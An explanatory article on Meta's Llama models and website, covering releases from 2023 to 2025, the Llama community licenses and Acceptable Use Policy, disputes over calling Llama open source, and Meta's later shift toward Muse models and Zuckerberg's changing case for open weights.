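# Meta's Llama website: its release posts, licenses and safety guides

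## What is Meta's Llama website, and what has it published?

Llama is a family of large language models from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A large language model is an AI system that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and the newest, Llama 4, in April 2025. It also built a website where developers could download Llama, read its license and technical documentation, and find advice on making safe products with it. Meta published its announcements separately, on its AI blog. In the summer of 2026, it moved the Llama pages into a larger developer site, where they now share a menu with a newer family of models, Muse.

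### What it means to download a model

A language model stores what it learns in training as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A "65B" model has 65 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. A model is open-weight if the company that trained it offers the weights for download.

Many AI companies never release their models' weights. Instead, a customer pays to have their software send text to the company's computers and get answers back through an API (an online connection between programs). Meta itself sells access to a model called Muse Spark this way. It opened the service to US developers in July 2026, at a starting price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy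 and Walters, 2026). A company that sells access this way can change the price, turn a customer away or retire the model.

Anyone can download, inspect and modify a model with open weights, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) explains. A developer can run the model on private machines without paying Meta by the token, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The conversations stay with whoever runs the model. Meta tells developers in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot view the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless they give that material to Meta or publish it.

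That privacy is a selling point, and it is also why Meta publishes so many documents with the weights. A company that runs an API can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser. Meta can't do either with a copy of Llama on somebody else's server, and it can't recall the copy to fix a flaw. So it sets rules in a license, which still has legal force after Meta loses control of the file. It publishes a model card, a short document on how it trained and tested the model, because the developer needs to know what the file contains. It also publishes a safety guide, because the developer, rather than Meta, now decides which safeguards surround the model.

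### The releases

Meta limited access to the first Llama model, which it then spelled LLaMA. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the weights under a noncommercial license to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. They had to apply through a link in the research paper, and Meta decided case by case. Five months later, Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 as free for research and commercial use, and every Llama since has been open to businesses.

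| Release | Date | Sizes (parameters) | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Weights for approved researchers only |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Commercial use |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Training on more than 15 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Support for more languages; permission to train other models on its output |
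| Llama 3.2 | 25 September 2024 | 1B, 3B; with vision 11B, 90B | Small text models; first Llamas to accept images |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B | A stronger replacement for the 70B model of Llama 3.1 |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Scout 109B, Maverick 400B | A "mixture of experts" design, trained on text and images together |

Meta kept a running list of releases in the README of its GitHub repository, and copies survive at ecosyste.ms and vc.compiler.company. The largest Llama model that people outside Meta have been able to download is still Llama 3.1 405B, which was released in July 2024, according to Capacity Media's *Meet Meta's Llama 4*. Microsoft's model catalogue entry *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B* lists improving other models among the intended uses of the 3.1 family.

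Llama 4's sizes are not comparable with those of the earlier models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Llama 4 splits some of its layers into "experts", and in Maverick each of those layers sends a token to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), only 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters are therefore active at a time. This makes the model cheaper to run, but all 400 billion still have to sit in memory, and Meta suggested using a server with several Nvidia H100 chips. Scout fits on one such chip if the developer compresses the weights. Anyone can download these models, but most people can't run them at home.

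According to the announcement, Scout has a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 10 million tokens, up from 128,000 for Llama 3. Meta trained Scout on stretches of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. To show that this worked, Meta reported tests of finding an item planted in a long text and predicting long runs of code. These tasks are easier than reasoning over a large collection of documents.

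### What became of Behemoth

The Llama 4 post also introduced a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta did not release because it was "still training". Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active at a time. Meta used it to help train Maverick through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match both a larger model's predictions and the training text. According to Meta, Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, then leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on several science and mathematics tests.

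Meta seems never to have released Behemoth. In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical survey with almost the same title as Meta's post, still listed Behemoth as a preview and only Scout and Maverick as open-weight releases. By August, Meta's product page, *Llama 4*, offered those two models and did not mention Behemoth. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay to disappointing internal results. Outsiders can use Maverick, which Behemoth influenced, but they never got Behemoth's own weights, so they could not repeat the tests Meta used to rank it among the world's smartest models.

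### The documents, and whom they bind

A Llama release consists of the model's weights and several documents, two of which bind developers who use the model. The Llama Community License is the contract under which Meta provides the model, and the Acceptable Use Policy, which the license incorporates, lists forbidden uses. Meta writes a new version of each for most releases, so a company using Llama 3 and a company using Llama 4 are under different terms. Meta publishes both texts on its site and in the GitHub repository, and shows them to anyone who requests the weights on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. The license text on the page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* defines "you" to include an employer on whose behalf an employee agrees, so the contract can bind a company as well as the person who clicks "accept".

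The model card is a data sheet and is not binding. Developers usually read it on GitHub or Hugging Face, since the documentation pages on Meta's site link to it there. The Llama 3 card (Meta, 2024), for example, lists the model's sizes, release date, context length and amount of training text. It also gives the date at which the model's knowledge stops, which is March 2023 for the 8B version and December 2023 for the 70B. It describes the source of the training text only as "a new mix of publicly available online data".

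Meta's use guide was first called the Responsible Use Guide and, by the time of Llama 4, the Developer Use Guide. It is advice, which Meta says in the FAQ that developers "should" follow, whereas the license and the policy are conditions of access. The site's Llama Protections section covers separate safety tools that developers can choose to run alongside Llama. These include Llama Guard, a model that checks messages for harmful content, and Prompt Guard, which detects attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

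The release post, on the AI blog, mixes technical detail with promotion (Meta described Scout as "the best multimodal model in the world in its class") and creates no duties for the reader. The FAQ, on the developer site, gives Meta's reading of its terms, with worked examples. It is often clearer than the license, but Meta refers readers to the license for the exact conditions.

### From the download form to a finished product

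Suppose a small company outside the European Union wants to build a customer-service chatbot on Llama 4 Scout. Companies based in the EU are excluded because the Acceptable Use Policy for Llama 4 withholds these image-reading models from them. The applicant fills in the form on Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models*, which asks for a legal name, date of birth, email address, country, employer and job title. Meta warns that it may deny access to applicants who use abbreviations or give an incomplete company name. The applicant then reads and accepts the license, and after approval Meta emails a personal download link. The process through Hugging Face is similar, but the review can take a few days, according to Meta's *Hugging Face* page. A saved copy of *Download Llama*, the screen that follows approval, reminds applicants that downloading a model means agreeing to its terms. The license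 and the Acceptable Use Policy apply from this point.

Next the developers need the model card, which describes what Scout can do, and the page on prompt formats, which explains how to mark off the instructions, the customer's question and the model's reply. They may then fine-tune Scout on their own support conversations, even in a language that Meta doesn't support, as long as they keep to the license and the policy. The Developer Use Guide and Llama Guard are relevant here. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows how an older version of Llama Guard works: it receives a conversation and a list of forbidden categories, returns "safe" or "unsafe", and names any categories violated. The company can use it to screen customers' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both, but Meta won't check whether it does.

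When the company launches its product, the license requires it to include a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". Meta says it isn't enough for a four-page article to mention Llama only on its last page or in a footnote. If the company distributes the model itself, it must include a short copyright notice. If it uses Scout's answers to train a different model and distributes that model, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".

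After launch, the company and any cloud provider it uses are responsible for customers' data, and the provider may add its own terms. The Acceptable Use Policy still applies if the product changes. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's power grid, which the policy forbids. But Meta can't see how a downloaded model is used, so it would have to learn of the breach from someone else.

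### Four addresses in three years

The site has changed its address several times, and old links to it are still in licenses and model cards. In 2023 Llama 2 was on Meta's general AI site, at ai.meta.com/llama. OSAI Index, a project that grades how open AI models are, still links to a Llama 2 download page there. By April 2024 the Llama 3 model card linked to llama.meta.com for the license. A year later Meta directed people to llama.com for Llama 4, and a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Llama (language model)* lists that as the official website.

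The site's latest address is developer.meta.com/ai. Meta does not seem to have announced the move from llama.com, but stored copies place it between 1 June and August 2026. The old menu was still on llama.com on 24 May and the download form was still there on 1 June. The earliest copies of the Llama pages at the new address are from August.

Some evidence points to July. The oldest dated item on the new site is the Muse Spark guide of 8 July, though Meta may have copied it from elsewhere. On Meta's AI blog, a copy of *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* from 9 July has no link to the developer site in its menu. A November copy of *Introducing Muse Spark* has the link, and its tracking code contains the digits 07242026, which look like the date 24 July 2026. It is unclear which old llama.com addresses now forward to the new site.

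The old site was partly out of date when Meta moved it. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after Llama 4 came out, the overview page, *Llama Models*, still described Llama 3.1 as Meta's most capable model.

### The site in late 2026

In March 2026, *Build the future of AI*, the AI page of Meta's general developer hub, was almost entirely about Llama. The new site opens with the line "Your next build starts with Muse." The menu in the 22 September copy lists the Muse models first, with Llama 4 and Llama 3 below them. The safety section still covers only Llama: Llama Protections, the Llama Defenders Program and the Developer Use Guide. In the Llama documentation, Meta's *Get started with Llama* lists Muse Spark first under "What's new."

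Llama 2 is missing from the main menu, but Meta notes in two FAQ answers that it works best in English and that its license forbids using its output to train other models. Its prompt format was on the old site's "Other Models" page in May 2026, and the new documentation has a section of the same name. Meta has also withdrawn at least one later model, the 70B version of Llama 3.1, from its download page and recommends Llama 3.3 instead.

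Meta's online service for Llama has also become less prominent on its website. In the April 2026 copy of Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, developers could download the models or use a "Llama API". By August the references to the Llama API were gone, and the API in the menu was the Meta Model API, which the site presents as the way to use Muse.

Unlike the Llama models, the Muse models do not share one license and one way of getting the model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported in April that Muse Spark, the first of the family, was Meta's first AI model without open weights. Muse Glimmer, which was on the site by August, has open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* notes that it has the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open source license that Meta did not write.

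The range has kept growing since August. By late September Meta had added Muse Spark 1.3, an image model and a transcription model to the menu. On 12 October Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a post on a new research blog separate from the old AI blog and the developer site, introduced a more capable model available through the API and Meta's coding tool. Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama it has released, as Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

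## Is Llama open source, and what does its license allow?

Meta has promoted Llama as open source since 2023. Most businesses can use it, alter it and sell products built on it without paying Meta, which is much of what people expect from open source. But the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, has twice rejected the label because the license shuts out some companies and forbids some uses. Whether OSI is right depends on the wording of the license and its attached policy.

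### What the license grants

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets anyone who accepts it use, copy, distribute and modify the model without paying royalties. A company that fine-tunes Llama owns its modifications, but Meta still owns the original model. The license has no end date, though Meta may terminate it if the licensee breaks a term, and the licensee must then delete the model. A business that keeps to the terms therefore doesn't face the risk, as API customers do, that the supplier will retire the model.

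A licensee also loses its rights on the day it sues Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its output infringes the licensee's intellectual property. A newspaper that uses Llama, for example, would have to stop if it sued Meta for building a model that contains copies of its articles. The licensee must cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over the licensee's use of Llama. Meta offers no warranty, and California courts hear any dispute.

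### Credit and names

Meta explains in its FAQ that the "Built with Llama" notice and the rule about model names apply in different situations. A product that contains Llama needs the notice. A new model trained on text written by Llama doesn't contain Llama, so it needs a name beginning with "Llama" but no notice. By the wording of the license, a fine-tuned copy of Llama needs both if the developer distributes it. A model that is kept within the company needs neither.

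The naming rule has no minimum, so a company that used Llama to write even a small part of its training data would have to put Meta's brand at the front of its own model's name. A company with its own brand may prefer to pay a fee.

### The limit of 700 million users

Under Section 2, if a company's products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release date, the company has no rights under the license unless Meta grants them. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion".

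Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, so the test uses a company's user count for March 2025. It applies only once. A firm that had 650 million users that month keeps its rights to Llama 4 even if it later grows to 800 million. A firm that had 750 million has to ask Meta for permission, even if it later shrinks to 300 million. A company founded after the release can't fail the test, however large it becomes.

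Each version has its own release date, so a growing company can be under the user limit for one model and over it for the next. A firm with 690 million users in August 2024 and 710 million in March 2025 could use Llama 3.2 without asking Meta's permission but would need permission to use Llama 4.

The count includes the users of affiliated companies, so a large company can't get around the limit by having a small subsidiary accept the license. According to the FAQ, the count covers people who use the company's online services, software or hardware devices. Meta doesn't explain there whether someone who uses two of the company's products counts once or twice, which could matter to a company near the limit. As an exception to the limit, a company of any size may use a finished product that another licensee built with Llama.

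Meta set the same user threshold for Llama 2 in 2023. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) discusses rivals the clause might affect. Snapchat had reached 750 million monthly users earlier that year, analysts projected 834.3 million for TikTok, and WeChat had passed the threshold in 2016. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, read the clause as a way to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Meta declined to comment.

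### What the Acceptable Use Policy forbids

Many of the bans in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* cover things that are already crimes, such as terrorism, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. The policy also forbids some lawful work, including uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", which appears to cover a civilian nuclear power plant as well as an army. Meta made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Its FAQ also invites researchers, governments and others to contact Meta about a prohibited use, and Meta decides case by case whether to allow it.

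The policy also bars using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. Meta's definition of critical infrastructure includes highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. The ban depends on the task rather than the type of company. For instance, Meta confirms that firms Germany registers as operators of critical infrastructure may use Llama for other work. The electric company in Meta's power-grid example could still use Llama to draft replies to customers' billing questions.

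Developers must not "allow others to use" Llama for anything on the list of prohibited uses, so they have to consider their customers' conduct as well as their own. They must also tell end users about known dangers and may not present Llama's output as human work.

Meta has added to its list of prohibited uses. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no clause about removing safety measures, but the Llama 4 policy forbids anyone to "intentionally circumvent or remove" them. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Llama 4 until it stops refusing dangerous requests therefore appears to break the policy, even if nobody makes such a request. Meta also added references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons, and a ban on connecting Llama to tools designed to produce unlawful content.

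The license incorporates the policy by giving its web address, where Meta keeps "the most recent copy". Neither document addresses whether later changes bind people who accepted an earlier version. Meta edits these pages. Its current copy of the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has a release date of 25 September 2024 but links to the developer site, where the Llama pages arrived only in 2026. The new links are harmless, but a company that relies on the license would be wise to save both texts on the day it accepts them.

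### Who is excluded in the European Union

Under the policy's last restriction, Meta does not license multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Meta gives no reason for this in the policy.

Since Llama 3.2, Meta's licenses have not given developers in the EU rights to models that accept images. Those developers could still use that release's two small text models, but they have no license for either Llama 4 model because both accept images.

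End users are exempt from the restriction. For companies, the FAQ bases permission on where the head office is. A startup based in Berlin may not build a product on Llama 4 Scout, but a company based in Boston may, even if engineers in its own Berlin office do the work and it sells the product to customers in Berlin. Those engineers may not use Scout for personal projects at home. If the Boston company also has a separate affiliate based in Germany, that affiliate may not take part in development or distribution.

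### How the terms changed between versions

| License | Month in which users count | Using output to improve other models | Credit required in products | EU exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | June 2023 | Forbidden | None beyond the license and copyright notice | None |
| Llama 3 | March 2024 | Forbidden | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | None |
| Llama 3.1 | June 2024 | Allowed, with "Llama" in the new model's name | "Built with Llama" | None |
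| Llama 3.2 | August 2024 | As in 3.1 | "Built with Llama" | Multimodal models |
| Llama 4 | March 2025 | As in 3.1 | "Built with Llama" | Multimodal models |

Meta made its biggest license concession with Llama 3.1. In the Llama 2 license, Meta (2023) had forbidden licensees to use the model or its output to improve any other large language model, and it kept the ban for Llama 3. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell compared the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licenses in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) and found that Meta had deleted that clause. A developer could now use the 405B model to write practice problems and train a smaller model on them, provided that the smaller model had "Llama" in its name when released.

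Mitchell also noticed that Meta had tightened the wording on when a product needs the notice. The Llama 3 license required it for a product that "uses" the model, and the Llama 3.1 license for one that "contains" it. An app that sends its questions to a copy of Llama on another company's servers clearly uses Llama, but whether it contains Llama is less clear.

Meta's FAQ is stricter than the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses it describes. Meta writes there that these licenses restrict training any other AI model on Llama's output, "LLM or otherwise", but the clause mentions only large language models. Using Llama 2's output to train a small spam filter would therefore comply with the text of the license but not with Meta's description of it. Only the license is a contract, so its narrower wording should prevail.

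### The objections to calling Llama open source

Point 5 of OSI's ten-point definition bars licenses from discriminating against persons or groups, and point 6 bars them from restricting fields of endeavor, meaning the kinds of work people do with the software. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023), a response to Llama 2, OSI found that Meta's license failed both points because its user limit excludes certain companies and its Acceptable Use Policy excludes certain kinds of work. OSI accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

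It objected only to the label, not to Meta's wish to hold back competitors. Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, explained the problem in The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023): "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." Linux is an operating system that thousands of companies, including Meta's rivals, share on equal terms.

OSI also objects to the use policy, because nobody can foresee every good use of a technology. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets because its license didn't limit what people could do with it. Meta's bans on uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled substances could likewise block work that benefits the public. OSI even has doubts about a clause requiring users to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

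In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* (2025), OSI repeated both objections for the Llama 3 family and added that the newer licenses exclude "any persons in the European Union from using the model". That overstates the restriction. People in the EU could still download the family's text models and use products that contained the multimodal ones. But Meta's label is still wrong, because a license that withholds some models from developers based on where they live discriminates against a group. The user limit and the use policy would also violate the open source definition even without an EU clause.

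The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which has its own standard for free software, reached a similar verdict on Llama 3.1 in January 2025. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *FSF* (2025), it told people not to use the license or any software released under it. The first requirement of the FSF's standard is that people can run a program for any purpose. The FSF argued that Meta was taking powers that belong to elected lawmakers by deciding which purposes were acceptable. It also complained that the license fails to address software freedom problems specific to machine learning.

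### Meta's answer

In January 2025 the home page of llama.com advertised "open-source AI models you can fine-tune, distill and deploy anywhere", according to a reader's comment on Slashdot. Meta is more careful in the legal part of its FAQ, where it doesn't answer yes or no to the question "Are Llama models open source?" It says instead that it licenses them under a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse. "Bespoke commercial license" is accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with the home page's use of "open-source".

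Preventing misuse is a reasonable aim for a use policy. A contract won't stop a determined fraudster, but companies with lawyers will usually obey it, and it gives Meta grounds to act against those that don't. Some Slashdot readers suspected that the policy's real purpose was to protect Meta from lawsuits by victims. Concern about misuse doesn't explain the user limit, because a company with 750 million users isn't obviously more likely to misuse Llama than one with 650 million. Kandaswamy's explanation, competition, fits the clause much better.

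The dispute over Llama's license is about who may use the model and for what, and those questions are the same for a model as for software. A defender of Meta could argue that a definition written for software doesn't suit a model, which consists of weights and training data as well as code. OSI accepted in 2023 that the term "open source" might not apply neatly to models, and it has since published a separate definition for open source AI, but it made its case against Llama without that definition.

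Llama 2 is more accurately called "open-weight" than "open source", but it was still unusually open for its time. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Robison that it was not fully open source but was "far more open" than other recent releases of leading language models.

### How a European index rates Llama 4

An outsider needs more than a license to study or rebuild a model. The OSAI Index, a European project, examines 14 features of each release, from training data to documentation. Its September 2025 entry for Llama 4 credits Meta with a model card that provides the required information and a description of the model's architecture. It also notes that developers can get Llama 4 through Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own computer.

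Most of the index's other notes are unfavorable. Meta published code for running the model but not for training it, and did not release a research paper with the model. The index found only a general description of the original training data and no disclosure of the fine-tuning data. It also criticizes the requirement to accept Meta's license and hand over "a large amount of personal information" just to inspect the weights. Replacing the license with a standard open source one would fix only this last problem.

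### Does Llama count as open source under EU law?

In the EU, the open-source label can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts some providers of free and open-source models from certain duties. They don't have to prepare documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who qualifies. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

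According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the license must allow unrestricted access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish details of the weights and architecture. Llama appears to fail these conditions because its license makes the largest companies ask permission to use it. The EU exclusion is a second problem because it restricts access where the law applies.

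The provider also may not make money from the model, directly or indirectly. The Commission counts offering a model under two licenses, or requiring user data in exchange for access, as monetization. Meta reserves separate terms for companies over the user limit, and its download form asks for a date of birth and an employer. Either practice might disqualify Llama, although Meta could argue that it collects the data to check applicants rather than to profit from it. Without the exemption, Llama would still be legal in the EU, but Meta would have more paperwork.

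### The licenses for Muse

Meta has since released one model on terms that OSI accepts. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters according to Patience (2026) in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, is released under the Apache 2.0 license. This license has no user limit, list of forbidden uses or regional exclusion. Anyone who passes the model on must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark any files they changed, but they can name their own model as they like. A user who sues over patents in the software loses only the patent rights that came with it, which is a milder penalty than the Llama license imposes for some lawsuits.

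For the much larger Muse Spark Open, Meta went back to a license of its own. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". "Many" suggests that some developers will have to pay or ask permission, but Meta doesn't specify in the post who they are or whether it has kept the threshold of 700 million users. Meta words the announcement more carefully than it did for Llama, calling the model "open-weight" throughout and using "open-source" only for another developer's app.

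## How did Meta's case for open models change?

In 2023 Meta defended open models mainly as a way to spread a useful technology and find its flaws faster. By 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was defending them as a safeguard against a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Meta also began keeping its best models closed that year.

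### Access and shared repairs

When Meta announced Llama 2 in July 2023, it called the model "open source" and argued that everyone would gain from access to it. Few businesses or researchers could afford to train a large language model, but many could build on one. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It also claimed that openness was safer because outsiders would stress-test the model and find problems that Meta's teams would learn from.

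In the cover letter to its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), Meta added an argument about competition. If Meta shared one expensive model, small companies wouldn't each have to train their own, which would save money, reduce carbon emissions and create a "more level playing field". Meta warned that without such sharing, safety work would be limited to "the individual attempts of a few large companies".

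The safety argument works better for ordinary software, where an update brings the fix to most users, than for downloaded weights, which Meta can't recall. Public testing also does little to stop people who want harmful output, and Meta conceded in the guide that illegal content, hateful content and bad advice might become more common as AI tools spread. In the announcement, Meta repeatedly limited its case to "today's" models, which left it free to decide differently about later ones.

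### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

Meta (2024) introduced Llama 3 that April as "openly available" in the title of its post and "open source" in the text. By then it was testing whether its models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it acknowledged that openness was "good for Meta" as well as for society. Three months later, in a post on Llama 3.1 quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), Meta used the term "openly accessible AI". It now also argued that open models guard against concentrating power "in the hands of a small few".

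Zuckerberg set out the full case the same day in a letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". It begins with a comparison to Linux. Large technology companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an operating system for powerful computers. Linux was free and anyone could change it, so developers kept improving it until it became the industry standard. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama becoming the standard as Linux had.

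The comparison with Linux is imperfect because thousands of programmers write Linux's shared code, whereas Meta trains every new Llama itself. Outsiders who fine-tune Llama mostly produce separate versions, although Meta can use the tools they build around it.

Zuckerberg then explains in the letter what Meta gains from giving models away. He had spent years building apps under rules set by Apple, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI model in the same way. If many companies built on Llama, they would also produce tools and cheaper ways of running it that Meta could use. He thought Meta would lose little by releasing its models, because rivals would soon match any single model and Meta didn't make its money by selling access. He wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg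 says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that skeptics thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by giving a powerful model away. A free model does the most damage to companies that charge for theirs, such as OpenAI. This reading is compatible with Zuckerberg's own account, and it implies that Meta would have less reason to give models away if it ever started charging for them too.

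Zuckerberg divided safety risks into accidents and deliberate misuse. He expected accidents to be rarer with open models because more people can examine the models. He relied on governments and large companies to counter deliberate misuse by individuals and small groups, because these institutions could run equally good models on far more computers.

That doesn't work against a state with plenty of computers, so he made a separate argument about China. He wrote that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because the weights fit on a small drive and most technology companies are poorly protected against spies, but it would keep them from American startups and universities. This assumes that theft is close to inevitable. A company can improve its security, and even a successful theft takes more time and effort than a free download.

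Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had already made a related case to the US Commerce Department in March. Meta argued that foreign technology might "become the global norm" if the government restricted the sharing of AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024).

### Llama in two militaries

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) that six researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's leading research body, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They wrote that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but didn't say how they measured this or whether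 anyone was using ChatBIT.

Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 and date its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. The February model was the first LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers. If China's military researchers used that model, Meta's vetting of applicants didn't keep the weights from them.

Meta's 2023 safety argument doesn't address ChatBIT. The researchers took a working model and trained it further, so there was no flaw for outsiders to find and repair. Meta called the use "unauthorized" under its Acceptable Use Policy, and Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little training data could achieve much. In a further statement, quoted in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), the company called the role of a "single, and outdated" version of Llama irrelevant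 because China was investing heavily and releasing its own open models. These are decent reasons to think that the harm was small, but they don't support the claim that openness makes AI safer.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, gave examples ranging from summarizing aircraft maintenance documents to helping national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. He also made the Linux comparison an argument about foreign policy. He wrote that the world would settle on one open standard for AI whether or not the United States took part, and that democracies would be better off if that standard was American.

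Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in a few days just to answer Reuters, but thought worry about such stories was part of the motive. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT in support of a bill called the ENFORCE Act. According to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, the bill could in effect have stopped American companies from releasing open weights. CNAS acknowledged the risks but sided with Meta on what it saw as the larger question, whether the world would rely on American AI or on increasingly capable Chinese models.

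Meta's two positions that week are hard to reconcile. If Llama can help an American contractor plan operations, it can help a Chinese institute do the same, and newer versions than the one used to build ChatBIT were free to download. An open model therefore gives the US military no exclusive capability. The United States might gain influence, however, as developers elsewhere come to depend on American models and tools. This argument about influence is the stronger part of Clegg's case.

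### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

Meta described Llama 4 as "open-weight" in its April 2025 announcement, and repeated that openness was good for developers, for Meta and for the world. On 30 July, Zuckerberg changed the emphasis in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but said it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

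SiliconANGLE (2025) saw this as a pullback that conflicted with the 2024 letter. Meta played down the change. In Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*, a spokesperson said the company had never released everything it developed and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models".

Zuckerberg didn't break a promise in 2025, because he had already reserved the right to hold models back. In April 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the release of Llama 3, he said that Meta wouldn't open a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. Nolan also recalled that Zuckerberg had left himself this "wiggle room".

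In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and presented it as the safer choice. In his 2025 letter, safety was his reason for being cautious about open releases. The letter set no threshold for what would be too dangerous to release, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether Meta was withholding a model for safety or for profit.

### The closed Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. It was the company's first model since it hired Alexandr Wang to run its AI work (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Wang came from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had bought a 49% stake for $14.3 billion.

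*Life After Llama*, an unsigned article in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by AI researcher Andrew Ng, called the change "a significant loss for the developer community". Many developers had built projects on Llama. The article also noted that Meta was testing paid access to the model with selected partners, which would make it a competitor of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Once Meta opened that service to US developers in July, one of Zuckerberg's main arguments from 2024 no longer held, because a free copy of Muse Spark could undercut Meta's sales.

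In August, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new Superintelligence Labs were "up and running", a later explanation that involved neither safety nor sales. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that the outlet had reported this plan as early as April. Meta may therefore have regarded Muse Spark as a pause in its open releases, although a reorganization doesn't by itself explain why a finished model should stay closed.

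### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg made his longest argument yet on 10 August, in a 6,500-word Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. His central idea is a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and government, and concludes that the way to make superintelligence safe is to give it to everybody.

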